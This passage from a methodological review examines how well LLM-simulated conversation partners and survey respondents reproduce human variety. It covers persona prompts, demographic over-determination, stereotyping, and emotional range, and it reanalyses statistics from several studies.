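standard deviation = √(1 − mean²)

Means of 0.89, 0.07 and 0.88 give 0.46, 1.00 and 0.47, which match the reported values up to rounding. Without gender, dispersion error falls by 61% on average.

For affect, the errors of dispersion give a more precise measure of the change than the rounded standard deviations. The unprompted error of 1.41 means that the standard deviation was 2.41 times the human one, since even a standard deviation of zero would give an error of only 1. The prompted error of 0.21 means that the standard deviation was either 21% above or 21% below the human one. A higher average share of emotion words usually comes with a wider spread, so it is fairer to divide each standard deviation by its mean. By that measure,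 the unprompted speakers varied only about 17% more than people. The prompted speakers varied 17% less than people if their standard deviation was above the human one, and 46% less if it was below.

If every simulated speaker discussed the same topics in the same proportions, all the entries of their covariance matrix would be zero and the error of dispersion for topics would be 1.00, which is better than the final prompt's 1.06. The measure therefore gives no sign of humanlike variety in topics. The chatbots did not necessarily discuss only a few topics, since the error would also exceed 1 if they varied widely but on different topics from people. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that topic improved only slightly and point out that they extracted a single topic from each long conversation.

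### Estimated scores and the real participants

Participants in the CANDOR surveys reported their age and sex, which can be compared with the lexicon's estimates. The actual ages come from Munin and colleagues, who give separate figures for first and later conversations.

| | Participants' own reports | Human speech, by lexicon | No prompts, by lexicon | Final prompt, by lexicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
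| Mean age | 33.2 and 34.6 | 19.6 | 30.7 | 28.4 |
| Standard deviation of age | 11.1 and 11.5 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Female, as a share of men and women | 56% | 94% | 54% | 94% |

The unprompted chatbots were closer than the prompted ones to the real participants in mean age and sex ratio. This was a coincidence, since nobody had told them to be any particular age or sex, but it shows how much the result depends on the measure used. If Lin and colleagues had compared the chatbots' estimated gender with the real sex ratio, they would have found that their final prompt made the error much larger.

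It makes sense to apply the lexicon to both human and chatbot speech, even if it misjudges human speech, because it may misjudge humanlike chatbot speech in the same way. A match then means that the lexicon classifies the two sets of transcripts similarly, not that simulated men sound like men. About 43% of the prompts must have described a man, yet the lexicon classified only 6% of the prompted speakers as male. It therefore classified at least 85% of the simulated men as female, as it did the real men.

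The instruction to speak informally and briefly may have been enough to produce this match, because it would have replaced long, essay-like turns with the kind of small talk that the lexicon classifies as female speech. The words "You are a man" or "You are a woman" may have had no effect.

The average error gives some evidence of whether each simulated speaker resembled its own human counterpart. For gender, a pair with the same label contributes 0 and a pair with different labels contributes 2, so the reported error of 0.20 means that the labels differed in one pair in ten. Pairing the speakers at random would give an expected error of 1 − 0.89 × 0.88, or 0.22, so the real pairs matched hardly better than chance.

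For age, the reported average error is 0.51. If both sets of estimates follow bell curves, random pairing would give about 0.52. If each simulated speaker held the same rank as their human counterpart, the error would still be about 0.47, because the chatbots as a group sounded nearly nine years too old. The reported error is close to the random value, which suggests that the close match in spread came from speakers who did not sound much like the particular people they represented. The age field may still have had an effect, because noise in the lexicon would weaken any real correspondence.

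CANDOR participants' choice of emotion words barely reflected their reported moods. Munin and colleagues compared 14 word-list measures of emotion with the moods participants reported before, during and after their calls. None of the measures had the expected significant association in both subsamples, and correlations between positive wording and positive mood lay between −0.14 and 0.07. LIWC's "affective processes" category also counts positive and negative words together, so a cheerful speaker and a bitter one can have the same score. A match on this category shows that the chatbots used emotion words about as often as people, whatever mood the prompt had described.

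### A design that isolates the persona fields

The "no prompts" and "best prompts" conditions differ in age, gender, mood, topic, informality and turn length all at once. Lin and colleagues recommend changing one attribute at a time, but they report such a comparison only for formality, and every speaker got the same formality instruction. Their results can't show whether the demographic or mood fields changed the spread.

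The simplest condition the experiment left out is the final prompt without the age, gender, mood and topic fields. If the lexicon still classified about 94% of speakers as female with that prompt, the gender field would have contributed little to the match.

A fuller experiment would use four versions of the prompt: style instructions alone, with age and gender added, with mood added, and with age, gender and mood added. Topic, model, temperature and number of turns would stay fixed. To measure the effect of the demographic fields, the experiment would compare the spread with and without age and gender, first in the prompts without a mood and then in those with one. If the two differences are not the same, the fields interact. For example, a described mood might make young and old speakers sound alike. Each persona prompt should run in at least two conversations with different partners, so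 that the between-speaker variance can be separated from chance. The partners should be the same in all four versions, because speakers adapt to their partners.

*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) isolates part of the persona in this way. The study simulates seven people who seek help from a chatbot. For the control condition, the researchers removed five blocks of text on personality and coping from the prompt. A program confirmed that the demographic details, scenario and task were byte-for-byte identical in both versions. The adviser model and temperature settings were also the same. Removing the blocks shortened the prompt from 6,243 to 1,723 characters, so a useful third condition would replace them with unrelated text of the same length.

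A persona field can also affect behaviour that it shouldn't. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) describes a test in which the persona prefers either high or low risk. The model then chooses a sales region, where the preference should matter, and the colour of a phone case, where it should not. Both questions are necessary because a model that ignored the persona would pass the colour test. In a conversation experiment, changing the age field should likewise alter the traits that differ with age among the human speakers, and no others.

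Finally, the researcher should check that conversations fit their own personas better than they fit other personas. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) does this with 75 personas in each of 20 combinations of settings, for 1,500 trials in all. It counts how often the best match for a conversation is the right persona, then shuffles the persona labels within each combination 10,000 times to estimate how many correct matches chance would produce. On the DiverseDialogue data, the same procedure would replace the rough calculation from average errors with a direct test.

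### Later experiments with newer models

GPT-4o mini is now far behind current models, and no one appears to have replicated DiverseDialogue on the CANDOR corpus with a newer one. The closest later experiment, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses conversations between people and chatbots. In it, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four language models about a subject of their choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o mini, then simulated each participant in the same experiment, using a profile from that person's earlier survey.

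Kirk and colleagues measured variety by computing the distance between the embeddings of different users' messages on the same kind of subject. Simulated users' messages were much closer together than real users' messages. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic comparing the two distributions of distances exceeded 0.90 for all four subjects, so the distributions hardly overlapped. The gap was widest for emotional wellbeing, where real users differed most. The simulated users also tended to recite their profiles, which Lin and colleagues had told their chatbots not to do.

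This result may not contradict the excess variety in DiverseDialogue, because the two studies measured different things. DiverseDialogue found the excess in simulated speakers without personas, on three word-based scores, and speakers can differ in their share of emotion words while all discussing the same few subjects. The excess may not be general even for emotion, since *REALTALK* (2025) found more variety of emotion and sentiment among people who had talked over 21 days than among the speakers in a set of generated dialogues.

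Kirk and colleagues gave every simulated user a profile, so their comparison with people does not show what the profiles contributed. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) comes closer to isolating this by comparing simulated users that have only a plain prompt with others that also have a persona from PersonaHub, a large collection of generated descriptions of people. The simulators included GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, and the human reference was 5,000 real conversations about coding. The personas did not capture meaningful variation in how users behave, and the simulated users still fell into similar patterns. However, the personas did not describe the people in the reference conversations, and a user's age or mood may matter less in a request for code than in a half-hour call with a stranger.

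## How demographic prompts change differences between and within groups

A persona prompt's effect on a model's output is easier to see in a survey than in free conversation, because researchers can put the same question to a real person and to a simulated speaker with that person's profile, and compare the answers without a scoring tool. Several such studies from 2026 look at how much the answers vary and whether the variation lies between or within groups. They find that, on most questions, simulated people with different profiles differ too much, and those who share a profile differ too little.

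### A correct total made of the wrong parts

The law of total variance also applies to groups instead of speakers, so total variance is the variance between groups plus the variance within them. As a made-up example, suppose half the speakers in each population are young and half are old, and the trait is each speaker's usual number of words per turn.

| | Human speakers | Simulated speakers |
|---|---|---|
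| Mean of the younger group | 18 | 16 |
| Mean of the older group | 22 | 24 |
| Between-group variance | 4 | 16 |
| Within-group variance | 21 | 9 |
| Total variance | 25 | 25 |
| Share explained by age group | 0.16 | 0.64 |

Both populations average 20 words with a standard deviation of 5, so the ratio of standard deviations is 1. But the averages of the simulated age groups are twice as far apart as those of the human groups, and speakers within each simulated group vary less. If each group follows a bell curve, about 19% of the younger humans use more words than the average older human. Among the simulated speakers, the figure is 0.4%, so a chatbot tested on them would almost never be tried with a talkative young user.

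The last row is R squared (R²), the between-group variance divided by the total. For a single grouping, statisticians also call it eta squared. A persona with many attributes needs a slightly different calculation, because hardly any two people share the exact combination. Researchers fit a regression that predicts each answer from the attributes, and compute

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictions / total variance)

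R² is 0 if the persona doesn't help predict the answer and 1 if it fully determines the answer. Like the intraclass correlation, R² measures a share of the variance rather than an amount. Multiplying it by the ratio of simulated to human variance gives the persona-explained variance as a fraction of the human variance, which can be compared across populations.

### Answers that follow the profile too closely

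Suchecki and Florès made this comparison for their 14,000 simulated respondents and the respondents' human counterparts in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. The persona prompt listed 31 facts: the person's country, nine details about their life, such as age, education and how well they managed on their income, and 21 ratings of personal values, such as following rules or caring for nature. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 15 questions on subjects such as trust, politics, immigration and religion. Each question went to the model in a separate call, so the model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

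The same kind of regression predicted the human and the simulated answers from the same 31 facts. Each regression was tested only on people whose answers were not used to fit it, so chance patterns could not raise R². The table gives averages over the 15 questions, with the variance of the human answers set to 1.

| | Humans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
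| Explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not explained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| R² | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |

(Because R² is averaged question by question, it differs slightly from the second row divided by the first.)

The persona accounts for 3.2 times as much variance in Gemini's answers as in the human ones, and for 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. It is a separate fault from low variance. The overall standard deviation of Gemini's answers is about 93% of the human one, so someone checking only the overall spread would have found little wrong. But for a given profile, Gemini's answers vary less than a third as much as those of real people.

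Repeated calls to GPT-5-mini showed that asking the same question again adds only 12% of that variation. This sampling noise has a variance of 0.098, about two thirds of GPT-5-mini's own unexplained variance, which leaves only about 0.05 for stable differences that the regression missed.

Prompted models greatly exaggerate the differences between groups on some questions and understate them on others. On whether children should learn obedience, the variance explained by persona was 1.217 in GPT-5-mini's answers and 0.228 in people's. GPT-5-mini's figure was larger than even the total variance in people's answers. On political interest, persona explained 0.208 in people's answers but only 0.100 in Gemini's and 0.054 in GPT-5-mini's, because both models described nearly everyone as quite interested.

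To find out which facts the models relied on, Suchecki and Florès divided the explained variance among the 31 attributes, crediting each with its average improvement to the regression's fit when attributes are added in random order. The models relied heavily on whichever value was closest in meaning to the question. When the question was how personally responsible respondents felt for reducing climate change, the rating for caring about nature accounted for 62% of the explained variance in GPT-5-mini's answers and 25% in the human answers. Country was the best predictor of the human answers, although it has no obvious link to the wording of the question.

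Much of the exaggeration therefore comes from the values and not from the demographic facts:

| Explained variance, in human units | Humans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.037 |
| Other facts about the person's life | 0.059 | 0.221 | 0.081 |
| Personal values | 0.072 | 0.310 | 0.351 |

Country and life facts together explain 0.118 of the variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, almost the same as the 0.119 in human answers, compared with 0.308 in Gemini's. GPT-5-mini might rely more on age or income if the prompt did not include the person's values, so its result does not show that a purely demographic prompt would avoid exaggerating group differences.

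Human answers might also look unpredictable because people answer carelessly or change their minds. Suchecki and Florès calculated that, for the median question, more than three quarters of the variance in human answers would have to be noise to close the gap in R² with GPT-5-mini. In the repeated survey that Ahn and colleagues analysed, about 39% of the variance was unstable, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

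### How many independent opinions a population has

If a few facts in the persona determine many answers, those answers will also be correlated. A simulated respondent's view on immigration would then predict its view on trust better than it would for a person. Suchecki and Florès measure this with the participation ratio. They compute the 15-by-15 matrix of correlations between questions and take its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one independent pattern of answers.

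participation ratio = (sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues)

If the 15 questions were uncorrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1 and the ratio would be 225/15, or 15. If all the answers were perfectly correlated, one eigenvalue would be 15 and the rest 0, and the ratio would be 225/225, or 1. Among the 12,442 respondents with valid answers from all three sources, the ratio was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. The simulated populations thus have a little over half as many effective dimensions as the human one.

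A little algebra turns these figures into correlations. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix add up to the number of questions, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared correlations in the matrix. For 15 questions,

participation ratio = 15 / (1 + 14 × mean squared correlation between two different questions)

Solving for the correlation and taking the square root gives a typical correlation of 0.20 between two human answers, compared with 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini.

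Noise affects the participation ratio more than it affects R². Careless answers weaken the correlations between questions, which raises the human ratio. If 60% of the variance in each human answer were stable, removing the noise would lower the human ratio from 9.67 to about 5.9. Removing GPT-5-mini's sampling noise in the same way would lower its ratio to about 4.1. The gap would shrink from 4.4 dimensions to 1.8, so the raw ratios probably overstate how many more dimensions people's settled opinions have than the model's answers.

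### Exaggerated gaps between demographic groups

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested prompts that left out personal values. They gave four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Llama 3) only the kind of background facts that a survey records about a respondent and, for Americans, the respondent's politics. The human answers came from the General Social Survey in the United States and the World Values Survey in 63 countries.

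Political views explained about 1.5% of the variance in how much real Americans trusted the people who run banks, but up to about 67% of the variance in the models' answers. For attitudes to the roles of men and women, political views explained about 10% of the variance among real Americans and between 60% and 69% in the models. Sonnet 4.6 also exaggerated differences between education groups on a World Values Survey question about whether government or individuals should take responsibility for providing for people. The share of answers at the high end of the scale differed by less than 5 percentage points between real education groups, but by 74 points in Sonnet 4.6's answers.

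These are the extreme cases. In the American data, the median excess over the human figure was between 3 and 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt, and part of that may be an artefact of sample size. Chen and colleagues computed the human figures from the full surveys but ran the models on only about 100 respondents per question. In a sample of n people divided into k groups, a grouping unrelated to the answers still explains (k − 1)/(n − 1) of the variance on average. For seven categories of political views and 100 people, this is 6/99, or about 6%. Sample size could therefore account for much of a median excess of a few points, though not for the 67%.

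The same problem affects the paper's warning to companies that use simulated respondents to choose a target group. Sonnet 4.6's gap between the highest and lowest groups was typically 2.3 times the human gap in the American data and 2.5 times in the international data. But small samples also widen such gaps. If 20% of people in each of seven groups held an opinion, and a survey reached 14 people per group, the highest and lowest survey results would differ by about 29 percentage points on average. A fair comparison would use equally small samples of real people.

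Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the influence of demographics more than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did, in both surveys and under both kinds of prompt that Chen and colleagues tried.

### Stereotypes in open answers

Multiple-choice answers can show that group members are too alike, but researchers have to read free text to see what the members have in common. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models cannot replace human participants*, compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. They ran the models in summer 2023, and the largest was GPT-4, so the results describe an earlier generation of models.

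Wang and colleagues asked some participants to answer as themselves and others to answer as members of a group they did not belong to, then compared both sets of answers with the models' text. When asked about life as a member of the group, the models' White, non-binary and visually impaired personas were closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers on most measures. GPT-4, speaking about immigration as a person with impaired vision, mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Wang and colleagues call this misportrayal. They attribute it to online text, which rarely identifies its author's background, and to the fact that much of the text about a minority was written by people outside it.

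The second finding was flattening, meaning that the models' 100 answers for each identity varied less than those of the group's real members. This held on every measure, with one exception for a task in which participants rephrased text positively. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five available options. Asked about life as a non-binary person, the models often returned to the difficulty of getting others to use the right pronouns. Some of the real participants used any pronouns, and one said his experience was much like that of a man who is not transgender. The models also exaggerated the differences between identities, so both effects were already present in 2023.

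Wang and colleagues argue that training inherently causes flattening, because the usual loss function rewards the most likely output. This argument is doubtful as stated, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. A model that learned perfectly and sampled from its probabilities would therefore reproduce the variety of its training text. The argument about authorship is stronger, since no loss function can recover information that the text lacks.

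They tried three remedies:

- **Names in place of labels.** A prompt with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought answers closer to those of real Black men and women than a prompt with the label "Black". Names made no such difference for White men and women.
- **Higher temperature.** GPT-4 matched the human variety of words only at a temperature of 1.4, where it began to produce nonsense. Even then, it fell short on the other three measures.
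- **Personas without demographics.** When the aim was only to collect many different answers, short descriptions of a person's pets, food and hobbies usually produced at least as wide a range as race or gender did. On one model, star signs were among the best.

Adding star signs to a prompt widened the range of generated answers, even though star signs probably don't make people answer differently. A wider range is therefore not evidence that the model reproduces real differences between groups.

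A later comparison suggests that stereotyped self-descriptions persisted after the 2023 models. Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* describes a study presented in January 2026, which tested more than 1,500 personas on models including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek v2.5. The researchers asked the personas to describe themselves and compared the replies with those of 141 real people of similar backgrounds. A persona of a 50-year-old African American woman talked about gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. Real people might mention one or two of these subjects, but they spoke more about their work, children, volunteering and health.

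Every persona with the same label receives the same set of markers, which sets the group apart and makes its members alike. This is another form of over-determination. But part of the contrast with human participants may come from the procedure. A persona prompt names the speaker's race and age just before asking for a self-description, while a survey participant may not be thinking about either. A fairer test would first remind the human participants of their race and age.

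### Whether more detail helps

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that giving the model more information, so that fewer speakers share a profile, can backfire. They began with personas that gave only age and gender, then added education, decision-making style and personal background. After each step, the models answered a fixed set of questions about tastes and attitudes. The researchers averaged each persona's hidden states, the lists of numbers inside the network from which it produces its next word, and measured the distance between each pair of personas.

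| Persona contains | Mean distance, 72-billion-parameter Qwen model |
|---|---|
| Age and gender | 14.38 |
| + education | 7.55 |
| + decision style | 6.33 |
| + background | 5.90 |

The distance fell by 59%, and it fell by nearly as much in a large Llama model. Longer prompts did not cause the decline. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues lengthened the description of the same attributes from 12 tokens to about 2,000, the distances did not shrink steadily.

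The finding concerns the inside of the network, though, and hidden states can move closer together without the answers doing so. For answers, the best evidence comes from an experiment in which Suchecki and Florès took detail away. For each question, they removed the three facts that had the most influence on GPT-5-mini and asked 1,000 personas again. Variances are in human units:

| | Full persona | Three facts removed |
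|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 0.613 | 0.428 |
| Explained by the persona | 0.427 | 0.230 |
| Not explained | 0.186 | 0.198 |

The answers became more alike with less detail, and the most common answer's share rose from 45% to 55%. Replacing the three facts with "not recorded" had almost the same effect, so prompt length did not cause the change. On life satisfaction, where the influential facts were income, health and main activity, only about a fifth of the variance remained. Relevant detail therefore widens the spread of answers on most questions, but the last row hardly changes. The detail adds variation between profiles, while differences among people with the same profile stay as small as before.

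Adding details about a respondent to the prompt doesn't reliably make individual answers more accurate. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) used 31 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey to compare prompts that described eight attributes of a real respondent with prompts that had no persona. With the persona, the share of exact matches went from 37.0% to 36.6% for Llama-2-13B and from 39.1% to 39.8% for Qwen3-4B. Neither change was statistically significant, and random guessing would have scored 27.3%.

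The largest shifts were in small groups. Among four farm owners, the persona raised Qwen3-4B's score from 33.6% to 39.5% and lowered Llama-2-13B's from 41.1% to 38.7%. Taday Morocho and colleagues warn that personas can move errors onto such groups while the overall score stays the same. But four people answering 31 questions give only 124 answers, so chance alone could produce shifts of this size. Both models are small, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so a current model might make better use of the eight attributes.

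In the digital-twin study by Peng and colleagues, much richer profiles barely improved accuracy. Twins given a person's answers to more than 500 questions scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only demographic facts. The kind of detail may matter more than the amount. Suchecki and Florès cite another study in which agents built from two-hour interviews predicted people's survey answers better than agents built from demographics.

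Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the choice of attributes matters more than their number. In their test of predicting whether a company's social media post would attract high or low engagement, groups of simple age-and-gender personas did best, with 61.8% accuracy, while groups of detailed customer profiles reached only 50.7% to 52.7%. But in a related test, rewriting one set of personas at different lengths produced accuracies from 53.8% to 63.7%, with no clear trend. That range is about as wide as the gap between the simple and detailed personas. The engagement test also averaged the personas' predictions, so it measured their accuracy as a group, not whether they vary as customers do.

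### What group averages and rankings are good for

Defenders of simulated respondents can accept most of these results. To learn whether pensioners worry more about the climate than students, a researcher needs the typical answer for each group, and over-determined answers are close to typical. In the European survey, Gemini's answers had a correlation of 0.59 with the expected answer for each profile, slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's.

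The order of the simulated averages is more reliable than their level. Over the 15 questions, the average simulated answer differed from the average human answer by 0.44 standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's simulated respondents rated other people's fairness more than one standard deviation higher than real Europeans do. After Suchecki and Florès subtracted such shifts, GPT-5-mini's answers were closer to the expected answers than real participants' answers were on 13 of the 15 questions. Differences between profiles can still be the wrong size when their direction is right. On social trust, for example, Gemini's differences were twice as large as expected.

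Suchecki and Florès also cite two studies that support this use. In one, adding the country to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, but the simulated answers did not match those of individuals. The other used a method that a software company developed with a manufacturer of personal-care products. Simulated shoppers ranked such products by how likely people were to buy them, and reached about 90% of the agreement expected when people answer twice.

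Asking models directly for the overall distribution of answers reproduces it better than simulating people one at a time. Chen and colleagues had the models give a probability for each option instead of choosing one. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the American results differed from the human ones by 0.011 to 0.023, compared with 0.056 to 0.090 when the models chose single answers.

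Suchecki and Florès therefore recommend simulated respondents for testing question wordings, early exploration, and comparing broad segments before a study with real people. Florès founded a company that sells synthetic samples, so he has an interest in finding such uses, though most of the results are unfavorable to the product. Even the segment comparisons need checking, because Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong group as the most extreme in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones, although the small samples would have caused some of those mistakes.

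None of this helps a developer testing a chatbot, who needs untypical users as well. Where a survey already exists, a model isn't the obvious choice for predicting individual answers either. Chen and colleagues built a table listing the most common answer among real people with each set of demographic facts. The table was right for 58.9% of the Americans they tested, and none of the four models did better.

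## Affective prompts and the range of emotion

An affective prompt gives a simulated speaker a mood, an emotion or an emotional tone, as when a developer asks for an angry or frightened user. Such prompts change what models write, but it is harder to tell whether they make a simulated population as emotionally varied as people. The studies that set the mood precisely had no human data for comparison, and few of the studies that did have such data controlled the mood.

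### Putting a mood into a prompt

Psychologists often describe a mood by its valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and its arousal (how calm or excited the person feels). Anger is unpleasant and excited, while boredom is unpleasant and calm. The psychologist James Russell arranged emotions in a circle around these two axes. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) explains that, in his account, valence and arousal describe an underlying feeling, which becomes a particular emotion when the person attributes it to a cause and names it. For example, a pleasant, excited state becomes surprise if the cause is an unexpected gift. Some studies add a third dimension, dominance, which is how much in control the person feels.

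The simplest affective prompt is a label, such as the phrase "moderately positive" in DiverseDialogue. A prompt can also give numerical values, such as a valence of −0.5 and an arousal of 0.866, or describe only a situation, such as an illness or a stolen bicycle, and leave the model to infer the mood.

Newer user simulators combine these methods. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026) gives each type of user a typical range for five states, including frustration and trust. The simulator draws a starting value at random from each range, then adjusts it to the situation. In *EIBench* (2026), the simulator updates scores for anger and trust after every turn and is prompted to give sharper, more clipped replies when anger exceeds 60.

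An affective prompt can affect the average emotion, the spread of emotion among speakers, and the way each speaker's emotion changes during a conversation, and these can change separately. In the three-tier method, disputing a charge adds 0.25 to every user's frustration, on a scale from 0 to 1. This raises the average but keeps the differences between users the same, unless some values would exceed 1, in which case the method reduces them to 1. If starting values are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.9, half of the users end up at exactly 1, and the standard deviation falls from 0.087 to 0.048 even though the average rises.

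### Cheerful in chat, distressed as patients

Without an assigned mood, simulated speakers in general chat are more positive than people. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models hold group chats in which each speaker had a different social role. They scored the sentiment of every utterance with VADER, a word-list tool, and did the same for two collections of human chat, PersonaChat and TopicalChat. The models were significantly more positive than the people in both collections, except that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did not differ from the people in TopicalChat. With about 179,000 simulated utterances and 320,000 human ones, even a tiny difference would be significant, but the models also used fewer words of disagreement and negation, which is consistent with a more positive tone.

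The people used more emotion words overall, so heavier use of emotional language does not explain the chatbots' positive tone. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, sentiment rose steadily as groups grew beyond five speakers, perhaps because each speaker was replying to others who were already agreeable. Bian and colleagues trace the bias partly to post-training. In two datasets used to teach models which replies people prefer, the preferred replies were more positive than the rejected ones.

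When models play patients, they err in the opposite direction. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, used transcripts of 21 practice interviews in which people played patients with breathing problems. They gave ten models the same cases and the same doctor's questions, 1,095 turns in all, and used a classifier to assign an emotion to each reply. The classifier labeled 69.3% of the human actors' replies neutral. The models' share of neutral replies was 18.3 percentage points lower, while their shares of fear and disgust were each 6.9 points higher and their share of sadness was 5.3 points higher. The table gives the size of each model's difference from the actors, in percentage points.

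| Model | Neutral | Disgust | Sadness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.7 | 8.4 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.7 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.9 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3 | 10.9 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.7 | 7.3 | 3.7 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.7 | 9.1 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 10.6 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 23.5 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 11.1 |
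| Mistral Small 24B | 26.6 | 6.8 | 9.0 | 10.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 27.8 | 4.7 | 6.8 | 16.3 |

With all emotions combined, Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the actors, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.090 (identical distributions score 0). Mixtral was furthest, at 0.249.

Length explains some of this. Mixtral averaged 89.7 words per reply and the actors 12.9, and a longer reply has more room for an emotional remark. But GPT-4o's replies were shorter than the actors', averaging 11.8 words. Its gap in neutral replies was still much larger than that of Claude Haiku 4.5, which averaged 36.0 words. Classifying each sentence separately, as *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) does, would reduce the effect of length. The disgust figures may also partly reflect the subject matter, since one patient coughs up green "gunk".

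The actors were not ill, and real patients may sound more frightened. Still, the results for chat and for patients are compatible if models exaggerate whatever emotion suits the role, much as they exaggerate the typical opinions of a demographic group. The role's average emotion would then already be wrong before a mood label was added.

### Emotion stated too openly

People in trouble often describe what is happening and leave the listener to infer how they feel. In *VicSim*, Li, Liu and Huang (2025) studied this using text messages that students and staff had sent to campus safety dispatchers. They trained Llama 2, a 2023 model, on real reports and had it continue conversations, given a summary of each incident. In one case, a person reporting noise wrote, "I keep hearing people slamming doors along the hallway". The simulated reporter also mentioned the doors, but added, "I'm really scared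 and I don't want anything bad to happen."

When speakers had to write several messages in a row, the simulated ones used an average of 0.74 positive and 0.27 negative words per message, compared with 0.35 and 0.17 for people. Much of this difference probably comes from length, since simulated messages averaged 17.3 words overall and human ones 9.8. If the messages in this test had the same average lengths, negative words made up about 1.6% of the simulated text and 1.7% of the human text. On that assumption, simulated speakers differ from people less in their rate of emotion words than in how regularly they return to their feelings. In long messages, the correlation between length and the number of emotion words was only 0.22 for people, who tended to express a feeling once and then give details, compared with 0.44 and 0.57 for the two versions of the simulator.

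The summary can also make the simulated user express emotion at the wrong moment, by carrying a mood from one part of an incident into another. One summary described a user who had become frustrated when nobody came to deal with a singing neighbour. When the dispatcher promised to tell the officers, the real user replied "Excellent, thank you", but the simulated user complained of growing frustration.

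### Change during a conversation

The largest reported difference between real and simulated emotion is in how it changes from turn to turn. For *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) generated 240 conversations between a chatbot and a user simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave each simulated user a profile from an American health survey, including a level of psychological distress, and prompted the model to shift its mood as it opened up or pulled back. They used HOPE, a collection of real counselling transcripts, as the human reference.

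For each turn, the researchers averaged the valence, arousal and dominance scores of its words. They then measured volatility, meaning how much these averages varied within a conversation:

| | Effect size | Chance that a real conversation is more volatile than a simulated one |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal | r = 0.92 | 96% |
| Dominance | r = 0.89 | 95% |
| Valence | d = −2.09 | 93% |

(The percentages follow from the effect sizes. The one for valence assumes bell curves.)

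Average arousal and dominance did not differ significantly, so comparing averages alone would have missed the problem. Average valence was lower in the simulated conversations.

These effects are very large, but they may be partly an artefact of turn length. The real clients usually spoke in shorter turns, and an average over fewer words is noisier. If the valence of single words has a standard deviation of 0.4, chance alone gives turns of four scored words a standard deviation of 0.2 and turns of sixteen scored words one of 0.1. The paper also defines volatility in two ways, first as the standard deviation of valence across turns and later as the average change between turns. These measures can give different results, because a client whose mood improves slowly and steadily has a large standard deviation but small changes. The listeners also differed, since the real clients spoke to a counsellor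 and the simulated ones wrote to a chatbot.

An earlier study, *Feel the Difference?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), avoided the problem of turn length by moving a window of ten words through each speaker's text, so that every score was based on the same number of words. It compared 58 recorded sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy with ten matched samples of generated sessions. The table shows the standard deviation of the clients' scores within a session.

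| | Real clients | Simulated clients | Samples with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.131 | 0.152 | 1 of 10 |
| Arousal | 0.111 | 0.101 | 6 of 10 |
| Dominance | 0.105 | 0.104 | 0 of 10 |

Simulated clients varied slightly more in valence than real ones and slightly less in arousal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that real sessions have more emotional variability, but this holds mainly for the counsellors and for arousal in the dialogue as a whole. The real sessions came from public video sites, and the search terms included "CBT role play", so some of the clients in them may have been acting.

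The two studies used different models, prompts and windows, so they don't settle how much flatter simulated emotion is. Rescoring the HOPE comparison with a fixed number of words would show how much of the gap remains.

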